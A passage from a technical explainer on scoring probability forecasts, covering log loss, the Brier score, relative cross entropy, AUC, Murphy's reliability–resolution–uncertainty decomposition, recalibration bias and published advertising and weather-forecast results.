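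Log loss can also become improper if its penalty is capped, a limit that the Brier score doesn't need. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, considers a log score that treats any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome as 0.1%. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.05% chance should then forecast 0%. If the event happens, both forecasts get the same penalty, and if it doesn't, the forecast of 0% scores slightly better.

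The lack of a maximum causes a different problem when developers use the score as a reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) studies language models that earn a point for a correct answer and lose points based on a score of their stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward with the Brier score as the penalty is p − p(1 − p), or p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always has a higher expected reward. With log loss as the penalty, the expected reward is p − H(p). An answer with a 50% chance of being correct then earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. The model would earn more by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, because the reward would be zero.

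An infinite penalty is sometimes appropriate. MacKay compares it to a gambler betting everything on the wrong outcome and having nothing left to play with. The same reasoning applies when someone might rely completely on a forecast of 0%, for example by leaving out a safety measure.

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues review 32 performance measures for medical models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. They class the scaled Brier score and the measures based on log loss as strictly proper, and consider them useful for comparing models on the same dataset. But they write that the values have "no intuitive interpretation", and leave these measures out of the core set they recommend for every study. They prefer to assess separately how well a model ranks patients, how accurate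 its probabilities are and how useful it is for decisions.

For yes-or-no forecasts, an evaluator can easily report both skill scores. If their signs differ, the next step is to examine the forecasts closest to 0% and 100% and ask whether any user would act differently on a forecast of 1% than on one of 10%. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses both the Brier score and log loss, but gives a skill score only for Brier. For log loss, it reports the plain difference between two models. The entropy of the events cancels out, leaving only the difference between the models' Kullback–Leibler divergences.

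### Ranking measures

*Ranking measures* depend only on the order of the forecasts. The most common is the *area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. A constant forecast has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

The example has 20 events and 80 non-events, which make 1,600 pairs of one event and one non-event. The event had the higher forecast in 819 of these pairs, the two forecasts were equal in 662, and the non-event had the higher forecast in 119. Ties count as half, so the AUC is (819 + 331) / 1,600, or 0.719. Lowering the 10% forecasts to 1% leaves every pair in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

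| Forecasts for the low-risk and high-risk cases | RCE | BSS | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% (the original model) | 10.1% | 9.4% | 0.719 |
| 1% and 60% | −10.1% | 5.8% | 0.719 |
| 10% and 73% | 1.9% | −1.9% | 0.719 |
| 0.1% and 0.6% | −129.9% | −23.9% | 0.719 |
| 20% for every case | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.500 |

The forecasts of 0.1% and 0.6% are the original ones divided by 100. Van Calster and colleagues imagine doing the same to a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC would stay the same, but doctors who followed its forecasts would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. The actual model had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women, although 23% more of them had malignant tumours than it had predicted. When the researchers recalibrated the model, all the strictly proper scores improved, but the AUC couldn't, because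 the forecasts stayed in the same order.

They still include the AUC in their core set, because a poor ranking suggests that a model needs better inputs, which recalibration can't supply. They call the AUC *semi-proper*, meaning that the correct probabilities get the best expected value, but so does any other set of forecasts that puts the cases in the same order.

For rare events, some researchers prefer another ranking measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be events, and *recall* is the share of all events that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises recall and usually lowers precision, and the curve plots one against the other. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using this area for medical decisions because it ignores the non-events that a model correctly leaves unflagged. Unlike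 the AUC, it also depends on the base rate.

Order mattered to Twitter because its default timeline showed users the tweets with the highest predicted relevance first. In 2020, the organisers of the RecSys Challenge ranked entrants separately by RCE and by the area under the precision–recall curve for each type of engagement, then added up the ranks. Belli and colleagues report that many teams exploited a flaw in how the organisers calculated the area. These teams submitted the same prediction for every tweet and got an area of 0.5, despite very poor RCEs.

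The 0.5 comes from the way software usually calculates the area. A constant forecast can only flag every case or none. Flagging every case gives a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate. Flagging none gives a recall of zero, and the software sets the precision at 100% by convention. The area under a straight line between these two points is (1 + base rate)/2, which is close to 0.5 when the event is rare. This area is the same for every constant, so a team could have had it with an RCE of about zero by submitting the base rate.

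With this method, a constant forecast can even score higher than a model that has learned something. In the worked example, the constant forecast's area would be 0.600 and the model's 0.577. For the 2021 challenge, the organisers replaced the area with *average precision*, which multiplies each increase in recall by the precision at that threshold and adds the products, without drawing straight lines between points. The model's average precision is 0.65 × 0.433 + 0.35 × 0.200, or 0.352, while any constant forecast gets the base rate, 0.200.

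## What does Murphy's decomposition show about where the skill comes from?

A model can lose accuracy in two ways. It may fail to separate likely cases from unlikely ones, or it may separate them well but give the groups the wrong probabilities. A skill score combines both errors in one number. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into terms that measure them separately, and later authors extended the split to log loss. In the worked example, the model's RCE of 10.1% is a gain of 13.5% from separating the cases minus a penalty of 3.4% for wrong probabilities.

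### Three terms from the Brier score

Murphy grouped the cases that had the same forecast. Suppose group k contains nₖ of the N test cases, all with forecast fₖ, and the event occurs in a share oₖ of them. The model in the example makes two groups, one with a forecast of 10% and an observed frequency of 10%, and the other with a forecast of 60% and an observed frequency of 43.3%.

Every case in a group has the same forecast, so the group's average squared error has two parts:

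average of (fₖ − y)² = (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

The first part is the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which remains even if the forecast matches the frequency. In the 60% group, the parts are 0.028 and 0.246.

The Brier score is the average of these errors over all the groups, weighted by size. Let p be the test base rate. The observed frequencies average out to p, so the average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) equals p(1 − p) minus the average of (oₖ − p)². Substituting this gives Murphy's identity:

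Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(oₖ − p)² + p(1 − p).

The three terms are *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities differ from the observed frequencies. It is a penalty, so lower is better, and Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, remark that "unreliability" would be a more accurate name. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies differ from the base rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. In the example:

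- reliability = 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.1)² + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.433)² = 0.0083
- resolution = 0.7 × (0.1 − 0.2)² + 0.3 × (0.433 − 0.2)² = 0.0233
- uncertainty = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1600

The Brier score is 0.0083 − 0.0233 + 0.1600 = 0.1450, as before.

Uncertainty is also the Brier score of a constant forecast of the test base rate, which is the usual reference in the Brier skill score. Dividing by it gives

BSS = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty = (0.0233 − 0.0083) / 0.1600 = 9.4%.

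The BSS is positive exactly when resolution exceeds reliability. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, calls a forecast "useful" if it meets this condition, and describes an invented forecaster who fails it. The true probability of the event is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The forecaster states the first five correctly but says 100% when the true probability is 55%. That one error raises reliability from zero to 0.034, which exceeds the resolution of 0.029, so the BSS is −2.2%.

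### A shorter derivation

Murphy's derivation was long and partly geometrical. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) gets the same terms by scoring three sets of forecasts on the same cases. The first set is the model's forecasts. The second is recalibrated, with each forecast replaced by the observed frequency in its group. The third uses the base rate for every case.

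| Forecasts | 70 low-risk cases | 30 high-risk cases | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 10% | 60% | 0.1450 | 0.4497 |
| Recalibrated | 10% | 43.3% | 0.1367 | 0.4328 |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% | 0.1600 | 0.5004 |

Adding and subtracting the same scores gives

issued = (issued − recalibrated) − (base rate − recalibrated) + base rate.

The first bracket is reliability, which is how much the model loses by stating the wrong probabilities for its groups. The second is resolution, which is how much the model would gain over the base rate if it stated the right probabilities for the same groups. The last term is uncertainty. Siegert proves that for the Brier score these differences equal Murphy's formulas.

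This rearrangement works for any score because it doesn't depend on squared errors. With log loss, reliability is 0.4497 − 0.4328 = 0.0169 nats, resolution is 0.5004 − 0.4328 = 0.0676 nats, and uncertainty is 0.5004 nats.

### The log-loss version

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score splits in this way. Reliability and resolution are averages of the score's own divergence, and uncertainty is its entropy. DeGroot and Fienberg had published the result for yes-or-no events in 1982, but few atmospheric scientists seem to have known of it, and Bröcker himself came across it late in his own work. For log loss, the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

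- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) KL(oₖ, fₖ)
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) KL(oₖ, p)
- uncertainty = H(p)

If the naive predictor forecasts the test base rate, its loss is H(p), so

RCE = 100 × (resolution − reliability) / H(p).

In the example this is 100 × (0.0676 − 0.0169) / 0.5004, or 13.5% − 3.4% = 10.1%.

Weijs and colleagues presented the log-loss version to meteorologists in *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score with Classic Reliability–Resolution–Uncertainty Decomposition* (2010), hoping to make them more willing to use the score. They interpret resolution as correct information and reliability as wrong information. The 100 outcomes in the example carry 72.2 bits of uncertainty. The model supplies 9.7 bits of correct information and 2.4 bits of wrong information, a net saving of 7.3 bits, as found earlier.

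The terms also show that the low-risk and high-risk cases each supply about half of the RCE, even though the high-risk forecasts depart much further from the base rate. The 70 low-risk cases contribute 5.1 percentage points of resolution and no penalty. The 30 high-risk cases contribute 8.4 points of resolution but lose 3.4 because the 60% forecasts are overconfident, leaving 5.0.

Recalibration alone could raise the model's RCE to 13.5% on these 100 cases, because it would remove the miscalibration penalty but leave the groups unchanged. Twitter's NRCE, which multiplies all the forecasts by one constant, reached 12.9%. To exceed 13.5%, the model would have to separate cases that it now groups together. Suppose a new input let it split the low-risk group into 35 cases with 2 events and 35 with 5. If it forecast the event rate in each half, and 43.3% for the high-risk group, its RCE would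 be 15.0%.

Bröcker gives a more general reason for treating resolution as a measure of information. One forecaster may be able to imitate another by merging some of its own forecasts or altering them at random, without seeing the other's forecasts. If the imitations relate to the outcomes in the same way as the originals, the first forecaster's resolution is at least as high as the second's under any proper score. The model with the divided low-risk group could imitate the original model by merging the two halves. A better-informed forecaster can still have a worse overall score because of poor reliability. When neither forecaster can imitate the other, the ranking may depend on the choice of score.

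### Same groups, different skill

The decomposition shows why the altered models in the comparison of RCE and BSS had such different scores. Most of them sort the cases into the same two groups as the original model, so they have the same resolution and differ only in reliability.

| Forecasts for the low-risk and high-risk cases | RCE (resolution − reliability) | BSS (resolution − reliability) |
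|---|---|---|
| 10% and 60% (the original model) | 13.5 − 3.4 = 10.1% | 14.6 − 5.2 = 9.4% |
| 1% and 60% | 13.5 − 23.6 = −10.1% | 14.6 − 8.8 = 5.8% |
| 10% and 73% | 13.5 − 11.6 = 1.9% | 14.6 − 16.5 = −1.9% |
| 0.1% and 0.6% | 13.5 − 143.4 = −129.9% | 14.6 − 38.5 = −23.9% |
| 10% and 60%, in random order | 0.0 − 26.3 = −26.3% | 0.0 − 34.4 = −34.4% |

The two scores give the groups nearly the same value, 13.5% and 14.6% of uncertainty, but they penalize errors in the stated probabilities differently. Weijs and colleagues describe the Brier terms as second-order approximations of the log-loss terms. They find that resolution and uncertainty behave similarly in both versions, while reliability differs sharply near 0% and 100%.

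A developer would respond differently to the last two rows. The model that forecasts 0.1% and 0.6% has a terrible RCE, but recalibration could recover all 13.5 points. The randomly ordered forecasts have a much better RCE but no skill to recover, because the event is equally common in both groups. Recalibration could at best replace every forecast with the base rate.

### Baselines other than the test rate

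The identity needs the test base rate, because p has to be the average of the groups' observed frequencies. If the naive predictor uses another rate r, such as the training rate, its loss is H(p) + KL(p, r), and the score gains an extra term:

RCE = 100 × (resolution − reliability + KL(p, r)) / (H(p) + KL(p, r)).

With a training rate of 30%, the extra term is 0.0257 nats and the RCE is 100 × (0.0676 − 0.0169 + 0.0257) / 0.5261, or 14.5%, as before. A model whose reliability penalty exceeds its resolution can therefore still have a positive RCE against the training rate. For the BSS, the extra term is (p − r)².

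Siegert thinks the base rate is often a poor reference if the outcomes follow a trend or a seasonal pattern, and his method can use any other forecast instead. He tested forecasts of Europe's average summer temperature for 1983 to 2009, using the continuous ranked probability score, a proper score for forecasts of a quantity. The skill score was 36% against the distribution of temperatures in all 27 summers, and 23% against a reference that started from the previous summer's temperature. Resolution fell from 0.079 to 0.043 because the better reference already captured part of the warming trend. Reliability stayed at 0.0016 because it compares the issued forecasts only with their recalibrated versions.

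### Continuous forecasts and bins

The model in the example uses only two probabilities, but most models give nearly every case a different one. If every forecast is different, grouping identical forecasts puts each case in its own group, with an observed frequency of either 0% or 100%. The recalibrated forecasts would then be perfect, and resolution would equal uncertainty. Any model, even one that produced its forecasts at random, would appear to reach an RCE of 100% after recalibration.

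Evaluators usually avoid this by sorting the forecasts into *bins*, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and treating each bin as a group whose forecast is the average within it. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* lists the need to round forecasts among the method's limitations. Binning discards the differences between forecasts in the same bin, so the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing:

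Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty + WBV − WBC.

WBV is the variance of the forecasts within bins, and WBC is twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes within bins. Both are averages over all the cases.

Putting all 100 cases of the example into a single bin, an extreme choice, shows how much these terms can matter. The average forecast is 25% and the event occurs in 20% of cases, so reliability is 0.0025, resolution is zero and uncertainty is 0.16. These add up to 0.1625, which is worse than the base rate's score and would imply a BSS of −1.6%. The within-bin variance is 0.0525 and the covariance term is 0.0700. Adding the variance and subtracting the covariance term brings the total back to 0.1450, because the event happened more often after a high forecast than after a low one.

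Stephenson and colleagues found the same effect in 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with only a few bins, the three standard terms added up to as much as 25% more than that. The researchers suggest including the within-bin terms in resolution. In their data, this made resolution much less sensitive to the number of bins. The difference between this generalized resolution and ordinary resolution measures how much skill a forecasting service loses by publishing rounded probabilities.

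Siegert's differences between scores always add up exactly, but they assign the within-bin terms to reliability instead. In the single-bin example, the recalibrated forecast is the base rate for every case, so reliability would be 0.1450 − 0.1600 = −0.0150, a negative penalty. Siegert takes a negative value to mean that recalibration has made the forecasts worse, and advises keeping the original forecasts in that case. Reliability would then be zero and resolution would be 0.0150. The BSS is 9.4% under all of these conventions, but the choice of convention completely changes which terms account for it.

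The method of recalibration matters too. Siegert converted the European forecasts into probabilities that each summer would be warmer than the one before. The 27 forecasts had a Brier score of 0.139, against 0.241 for the base rate. He recalibrated them with five bins and with logistic regression, which fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the outcomes.

| Recalibration method | Brier score after recalibration | Reliability | BSS after recalibration |
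|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.139 | – | 42% |
| Five equal bins | 0.116 | 0.022 | 52% |
| Logistic regression, minimizing the Brier score | 0.128 | 0.010 | 47% |
| Logistic regression, minimizing log loss | 0.138 | 0.001 | 43% |

An evaluator could report almost no miscalibration or a substantial amount from the same 27 forecasts. Each bin held only 4 to 8 forecasts, so the observed frequencies were very uncertain. All 8 summers in the top bin were warmer than the summer before, so the binned recalibration would forecast 100% for any later summer in that bin. If one of those summers were cooler, the log loss would be infinite.

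### Why the recalibrated score looks too good

Recalibrated forecasts have an unfair advantage because they use the outcomes of the same cases they are scored on. Bröcker's later paper, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011), warns that the sample decomposition overstates how much recalibration could improve the score, and that an assessment based on it alone will be misleading.

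The size of the error depends on the number of groups. Suppose we divide the 100 cases at random into ten groups of ten. The groups contain no information, but by chance some will have no events and others will have four or five. Forecasting each group's observed frequency would give an average RCE of about 10% on the same cases, roughly the same as the model in the example got from real skill. On new cases, those frequencies would score worse than the base-rate forecast.

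The model's 13.5% is less inflated because there are only two groups, but the error still matters. By a standard approximation, each frequency estimated from the data makes the total log loss on those data about one nat lower than on an equally large set of new cases. Two frequencies therefore lower the loss by about 2 nats over 100 cases, which adds about 4 percentage points to the RCE. A developer who learned the frequencies of 10% and 43.3% from these cases and applied them to 100 new ones should expect an RCE of about 9.5%. This is slightly below the 10.1% of the original forecasts, which don't have this bias because they did not use the outcomes. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, the inflation would be only 0.4 points, and recalibration would clearly be worthwhile.

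Luck also inflates the reliability penalty. Even if 60% were the correct probability for the high-risk group, the event would rarely occur in exactly 18 of the 30 cases, and about 5% of the time it would occur in 13 or fewer. A perfectly calibrated model with two groups would have an average log-loss penalty of about 0.010 nats over 100 cases, more than half of the 0.0169 in the example.

Ferro and Fricker (2012) studied these biases for the Brier score. The usual formulas overestimate reliability and underestimate uncertainty, while resolution can be too high or too low. They proved that no decomposition can be free of bias, but proposed corrections that reduce it. The correction to reliability subtracts an estimate of how far each observed frequency would stray from its true value by chance:

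corrected reliability = reliability − (1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) / (nₖ − 1).

The correction to resolution subtracts the same sum and adds p(1 − p)/(N − 1). The correction to uncertainty adds that term too. The Brier score stays the same.

| Term | Usual formula | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0083 | 0.0049 |
| Resolution | 0.0233 | 0.0215 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.1616 |
| Brier score | 0.1450 | 0.1450 |

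In the example, the correction makes the reliability penalty about two fifths smaller, so much of the model's apparent overconfidence could be due to chance. Siegert tested the corrections on 100 simulated sets of 250 forecasts from his invented forecaster. The usual formula overestimated resolution by 0.0032 on average, about a tenth of its true value, and the correction reduced that error by nine tenths. The correction to reliability worked less well, overshooting slightly and changing the average error from 0.0032 to −0.0012.

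In larger samples, the corrections hardly affect the estimate of skill. Siegert also analysed ten years of daily forecasts of the probability that the next day's temperature in Dresden would be more than 5°C above the seasonal normal. The correction roughly halved the reliability term, from 0.0009 to 0.0004, but reduced the resolution term only from 0.0542 to 0.0537.

### Letting the data choose the bins

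An evaluator has to choose the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted observed frequencies against forecasts of rain in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and got very different pictures with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts can be unstable too, because many forecasts often share the probability at the boundary between two bins.

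Their remedy is *isotonic regression*, which finds the best recalibrated probabilities for which a higher forecast never receives a lower recalibrated probability. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes them. It starts with each distinct forecast in its own bin, ordered from lowest to highest. Wherever a bin has a higher observed frequency than the next one up, the algorithm merges the two and uses their combined frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall from one bin to the next.

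Suppose six forecasts of 5%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 60% and 80% have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The event at 15% comes before a non-event at 30%, so the algorithm merges those two cases into a group with a frequency of one half. That is still higher than the frequency of zero at 45%, so it adds the third case and the frequency becomes one third. The frequencies now never fall as the forecasts rise, so the recalibrated probabilities are 0% for the first case, 33% for the next three and 100% for the last two.

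The evaluator then applies Siegert's differences to the issued forecasts, the isotonic ones and the base rate. Dimitriadis and colleagues call the results *miscalibration* and *discrimination* instead of reliability and resolution. They prove that neither can be negative under any proper score, and that the terms always add up exactly. If there are only a few distinct forecasts and their observed frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise, the Brier terms equal Murphy's. In the worked example, the observed frequency rises with the forecast from 10% to 43.3%, so the terms don't change.

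The two methods differ for a model that ranks cases backwards. If the model in the example had given 60% to the low-risk group and 10% to the high-risk group, Murphy's resolution would be the same as before, since it depends only on the observed frequencies. Isotonic regression would merge the two groups, because its estimated frequencies cannot fall as the forecast rises, and its discrimination term would be zero. This restriction also keeps it from fitting every random rise and fall in the data. In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that isotonic regression usually estimated the true frequencies more accurately than binning did. Binning did slightly better only when it used very few bins and the true frequencies hardly varied with the forecast.

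Isotonic regression removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but not the optimism that Bröcker described, because it is still fitted to the outcomes it is scored on. The six forecasts above have an RCE of 12.6% against their 50% base rate. Isotonic recalibration raises this to 54.1%, but developers shouldn't expect that score on new cases. To find out what recalibration would achieve, they have to test it on other data.

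The forecasts for Niamey cover 92 days from July to September 2016 and come from four methods. The first is the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where the probability of rain is the share of the 52 model runs that predict it. The second is a statistically corrected version of that ensemble, the third is an extended form of climatology, and the fourth is a statistical model fitted only to past data. The last two columns of the table give skill scores calculated from the published terms.

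| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | BSS | BSS after recalibration on the same days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | −9.0% | 18.0% |
| Corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 4.9% | 12.3% |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 4.1% | 13.1% |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 15.6% | 23.0% |

The ensemble had the second-best discrimination of the four, so it contained information about which days would be wet, but its poorly calibrated probabilities made its BSS negative. When between 40% and 81% of the runs predicted rain, it rained on 48% of days, whether the share was near the bottom or the top of that range. The statistical correction removed nearly three quarters of the miscalibration, but discrimination also fell by about a third, and the BSS rose to only 4.9%. The statistical model and the corrected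 ensemble were almost equally well calibrated, so nearly all of the gap between their scores came from the statistical model's better discrimination.

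## How large is a good score, and can scores be compared across datasets?

Correcting the probabilities for the two groups in the worked example would raise the model's RCE from 10.1% to 13.5% on the same cases, still far below 100%. Inputs rarely carry enough information to forecast every outcome with certainty, so an RCE of 10% can be close to the best possible score, or a poor one if the event is easy to predict.

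### The attainable ceiling

Suppose the true probability is 10% for every low-risk case and 43.3% for every high-risk case, and no available input can split either group further. The resolution found earlier, 0.0676 nats, is then the largest possible gain over the base rate. Information theorists call this gain the *mutual information* between the inputs and the outcome. Written as I, it sets the ceiling:

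highest attainable RCE = 100 × I / H(p).

In the example, the maximum score is the recalibrated score of 13.5%, and the model's gain of 0.0507 nats is three quarters of the maximum gain.

Even with useful inputs, the highest achievable expected RCE can be low. The table gives the expected RCE of a forecaster who knows the true probability for every case.

| True probabilities | Base rate | Highest attainable RCE |
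|---|---|---|
| 1% or 3%, equally often | 2% | 2.7% |
| 10% for 70% of cases, 43.3% for the rest | 20% | 13.5% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 27.9% |
| 5% or 95%, equally often | 50% | 71.4% |

If the first row describes clicks on ads, the forecaster knows exactly which ads are three times as likely to attract a click, yet scores only 2.7%. The score is low because people ignore nearly all the ads in both groups, and the inputs don't show which few they will click.

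Wheatcroft objects to skill scores partly for this reason. Weather forecasters start from imperfect measurements of the atmosphere, so even a perfect model could give only probabilities. A score well below 100% then suggests room for improvement where there may be none. Wheatcroft would find it more useful to divide the model's gain by the gain of the best possible probability forecast, which would give the model in the example 75% instead of 10.1%. But he concedes that in practice nobody knows what the best possible forecast would score.

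Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, define the ceiling by the information the forecaster has. A developer can raise this ceiling by finding new inputs, as in the earlier example where splitting the low-risk group allowed an RCE of 15.0%. Pohle and colleagues agree that the ceiling is usually unknown. A high score on a large test set shows that the ceiling is at least about that high, but a low score could be due to either the model or its inputs.

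### Twitter's results in 2019

Ktena and colleagues published RCE scores from Twitter's working advertising system. The training system labelled each new video ad as "not clicked" and added a second, corrected record if a user clicked later. A model trained on these records with ordinary log loss underestimates the chance of a click, so the team tested four alternatives.

One of them, *fake negative calibration*, corrects each forecast by dividing it by one minus itself. If users click on 25 of 100 ads, the system creates 125 records, of which 25 are clicks. A model trained on these records will forecast 20%, and the correction gives 0.2/0.8, the correct 25%.

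The team trained its models on 668 million examples from four days and tested them on 7 million from the next day. The table gives the median RCE of eight runs. The second model combines a linear model with a neural network.

| Training method | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 5.48% | 7.81% |
| Delayed feedback loss | 10.59% | 12.11% |
| Positive–unlabelled loss | 10.65% | 13.57% |
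| Fake negative weighting | 11.30% | 13.54% |
| Fake negative calibration | 12.41% | 13.58% |

Fake negative calibration raised the neural network's RCE from 7.81% to 13.58%, but the area under its precision–recall curve, which measures ranking, rose only from 0.587 to 0.592. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from better probabilities rather than better ranking.

The paper's abstract reports a 3% RCE improvement over the previous state of the art. This appears to be the 2.99-point gap between the best neural network and logistic regression with delayed feedback loss, an older method. When both models use the neural network, the gap is 1.47 points.

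The team then ran the neural network on live traffic for a week, with each version handling 1% of it. Fake negative weighting had a pooled RCE of 13.39%, compared with 7.68% for ordinary log loss, and earned 55% more revenue per thousand ad requests. The click-through rate on paid ads rose by 23%. Positive–unlabelled loss had nearly tied for the best offline score, but its training became unstable after two days.

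These results don't mean that six points of RCE are generally worth 55% more revenue. The version with ordinary log loss had a known fault that distorted its click probabilities, and the experiment ignored limits on advertisers' budgets.

A model with a higher score can even perform worse in live use. Yi and colleagues describe a Bing model that improved relative information gain, their name for the same ratio, by 19.5% in offline tests but produced about 10% fewer ad clicks per page of search results on live traffic. The model greatly overestimated click rates for ads that few people click, so Bing showed more of them. This error was not visible in the overall score because the score averages over all ads, including many that Bing would rarely show.

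### Recovering the baseline from published figures

Anyone who has both a model's log loss and its RCE can work out the baseline's loss:

CE of the naive predictor = CE of the model / (1 − RCE/100).

Logistic regression with fake negative calibration had a log loss of 0.5641 and an RCE of 12.41%, so the naive loss was 0.5641 / 0.8759, or 0.644 nats. Seven of the ten results in the table give the same figure. If the click rate was the same in the training and test data, this loss means that users clicked on about 34% of the ads in the test data.

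That is surprisingly high, because Ktena and colleagues say that users click on only a small fraction of ads. The team discarded 95% of the non-clicks from its training data, which would raise a click rate of 2.6% to about 34%. But the paper describes discarding 95% of both clicks and non-clicks from the test data, which would leave the rate unchanged. The published figures don't explain this discrepancy.

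The same calculation can expose errors. The two results for delayed feedback loss imply naive losses of 0.640 and 0.658, although all the models should share one baseline. In both cases, the published log loss matches the published area under the precision–recall curve to four decimal places, so someone probably copied the wrong number.

The team also tested logistic regression on Criteo's public data about purchases after a click. Training with ordinary log loss gave a loss of 0.3963 and an RCE of 17.26%, while training with delayed feedback loss gave a loss of 0.3970 and an RCE of 17.32%. Delayed feedback loss therefore has both the higher loss and the higher RCE, which is impossible if both RCEs use the same baseline.

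The published figures for the other four methods all imply a naive loss of 0.479, but those for delayed feedback loss imply 0.480. With a naive loss of 0.479, its published log loss would give an RCE of about 17.1%, and it would rank third instead of first. The team notes that the difference between the top two methods is not statistically significant, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

### How small a gain is worth having

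Large advertising companies now report much smaller gains than Twitter did in 2019, because they measure their gains against strong existing models. They usually report the change in normalized entropy, which equals one minus RCE when RCE is expressed as a fraction.

- *Kunlun* reports gains of 0.31% to 0.79% over an earlier Meta model, depending on the amount of computation. After deployment, the new design improved Meta's main advertising metrics by 1.2%.
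- *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) tests a way to filter synthetic training data for an advertising model. Unfiltered data made normalized entropy 0.211% worse, while filtered data made it 0.096% better. The paper describes this gain as "far beyond the industrial significance threshold".
- *SIDE* (2025) reports gains of about 0.004% to 0.019% from adding individual features to a large ad-ranking model.

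In the worked example, a 0.096% cut in normalized entropy would raise the RCE only from 10.13% to 10.22%. A company that shows billions of ads can measure and profit from such a gain, but on 100 cases it would be indistinguishable from noise.

McFadden's pseudo-R² is RCE divided by 100. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that values between 0.2 and 0.4 show an excellent fit. They usually trace it to McFadden's 1977 review of models of how people travel, *Quantitative Methods for Analyzing Travel Behaviour of Individuals*. Such models treat choices as partly random, so a value of 1 would contradict their assumptions.

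The rule is hard to apply without knowing the baseline. Mokhtarian (2016), in *Discrete choice models' ρ2*, notes that analysts typically compare a model with either equal probabilities for all options or each option's market share. The model in the worked example scores 0.351 against the first baseline, which would count as excellent, but only 0.101 against the second, which would not.

### Comparing scores across datasets

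A gain of 0.05 nats per case is 10% of the baseline's loss when the base rate is 20%, but 51% when it is 2%. The gain is much harder to achieve at the 2% base rate. For example, if 200 events occur in 10,000 cases, a model could gain about 0.05 nats per case by picking out 300 cases that contain 160 of the events and forecasting the correct event rate for those cases and for the rest. At a 20% base rate, the rough division into two groups in the worked example is enough.

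Dividing by the baseline's loss therefore partly adjusts for how rare the event is, but it does not make scores from different datasets comparable. Yi and colleagues found that the same model's relative information gain fell as the click rate in the test data rose. They advise against comparing the measure across datasets with different click rates, and say that a single score is not enough to judge a model by. Statistical Horizons, a company that teaches statistics, notes that McFadden's measure tends to be larger when the event is very rare or very common.

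The score can also move the other way. Suppose an evaluator produced the 100 cases in the worked example by discarding 95% of the non-events from a larger test set, which had 20 events and 1,600 non-events. This multiplied the odds of the event by 20, so forecasts of 10% and 60% in the reduced set correspond to 0.55% and 7.0% in the full one.

| | Full data | After discarding 95% of non-events |
|---|---|---|
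| Base rate | 1.2% | 20% |
| Model's forecasts | 0.55% and 7.0% | 10% and 60% |
| Naive loss (nats) | 0.0665 | 0.5004 |
| Model's loss (nats) | 0.0633 | 0.4497 |
| AUC | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| RCE | 4.8% | 10.1% |

The model separates events from non-events equally well in both columns, but its RCE is more than twice as high in the reduced data. In the full data, fewer than 4% of cases have the event even in the high-risk group, so most of the uncertainty remains once a case's group is known. A rarer event can raise or lower RCE, depending on what else changes with the base rate.

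Evaluators can undo the effect of discarding cases by reweighting the non-events, as before, and converting the forecasts back. They can also reweight two test sets to the same target rate, as Ferrer and Ramos suggest for a single model. But test sets with the same rate can still differ in how well their inputs predict the outcome. *Kunlun* warns that normalized entropy isn't comparable even between its own small and large models, because they use different input features.

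Tejera Vicente and colleagues tested one method on three datasets and got very different scores. The figures are averages over several test periods.

| Dataset | Log loss (nats) | RCE |
|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1215 | 36.7% |
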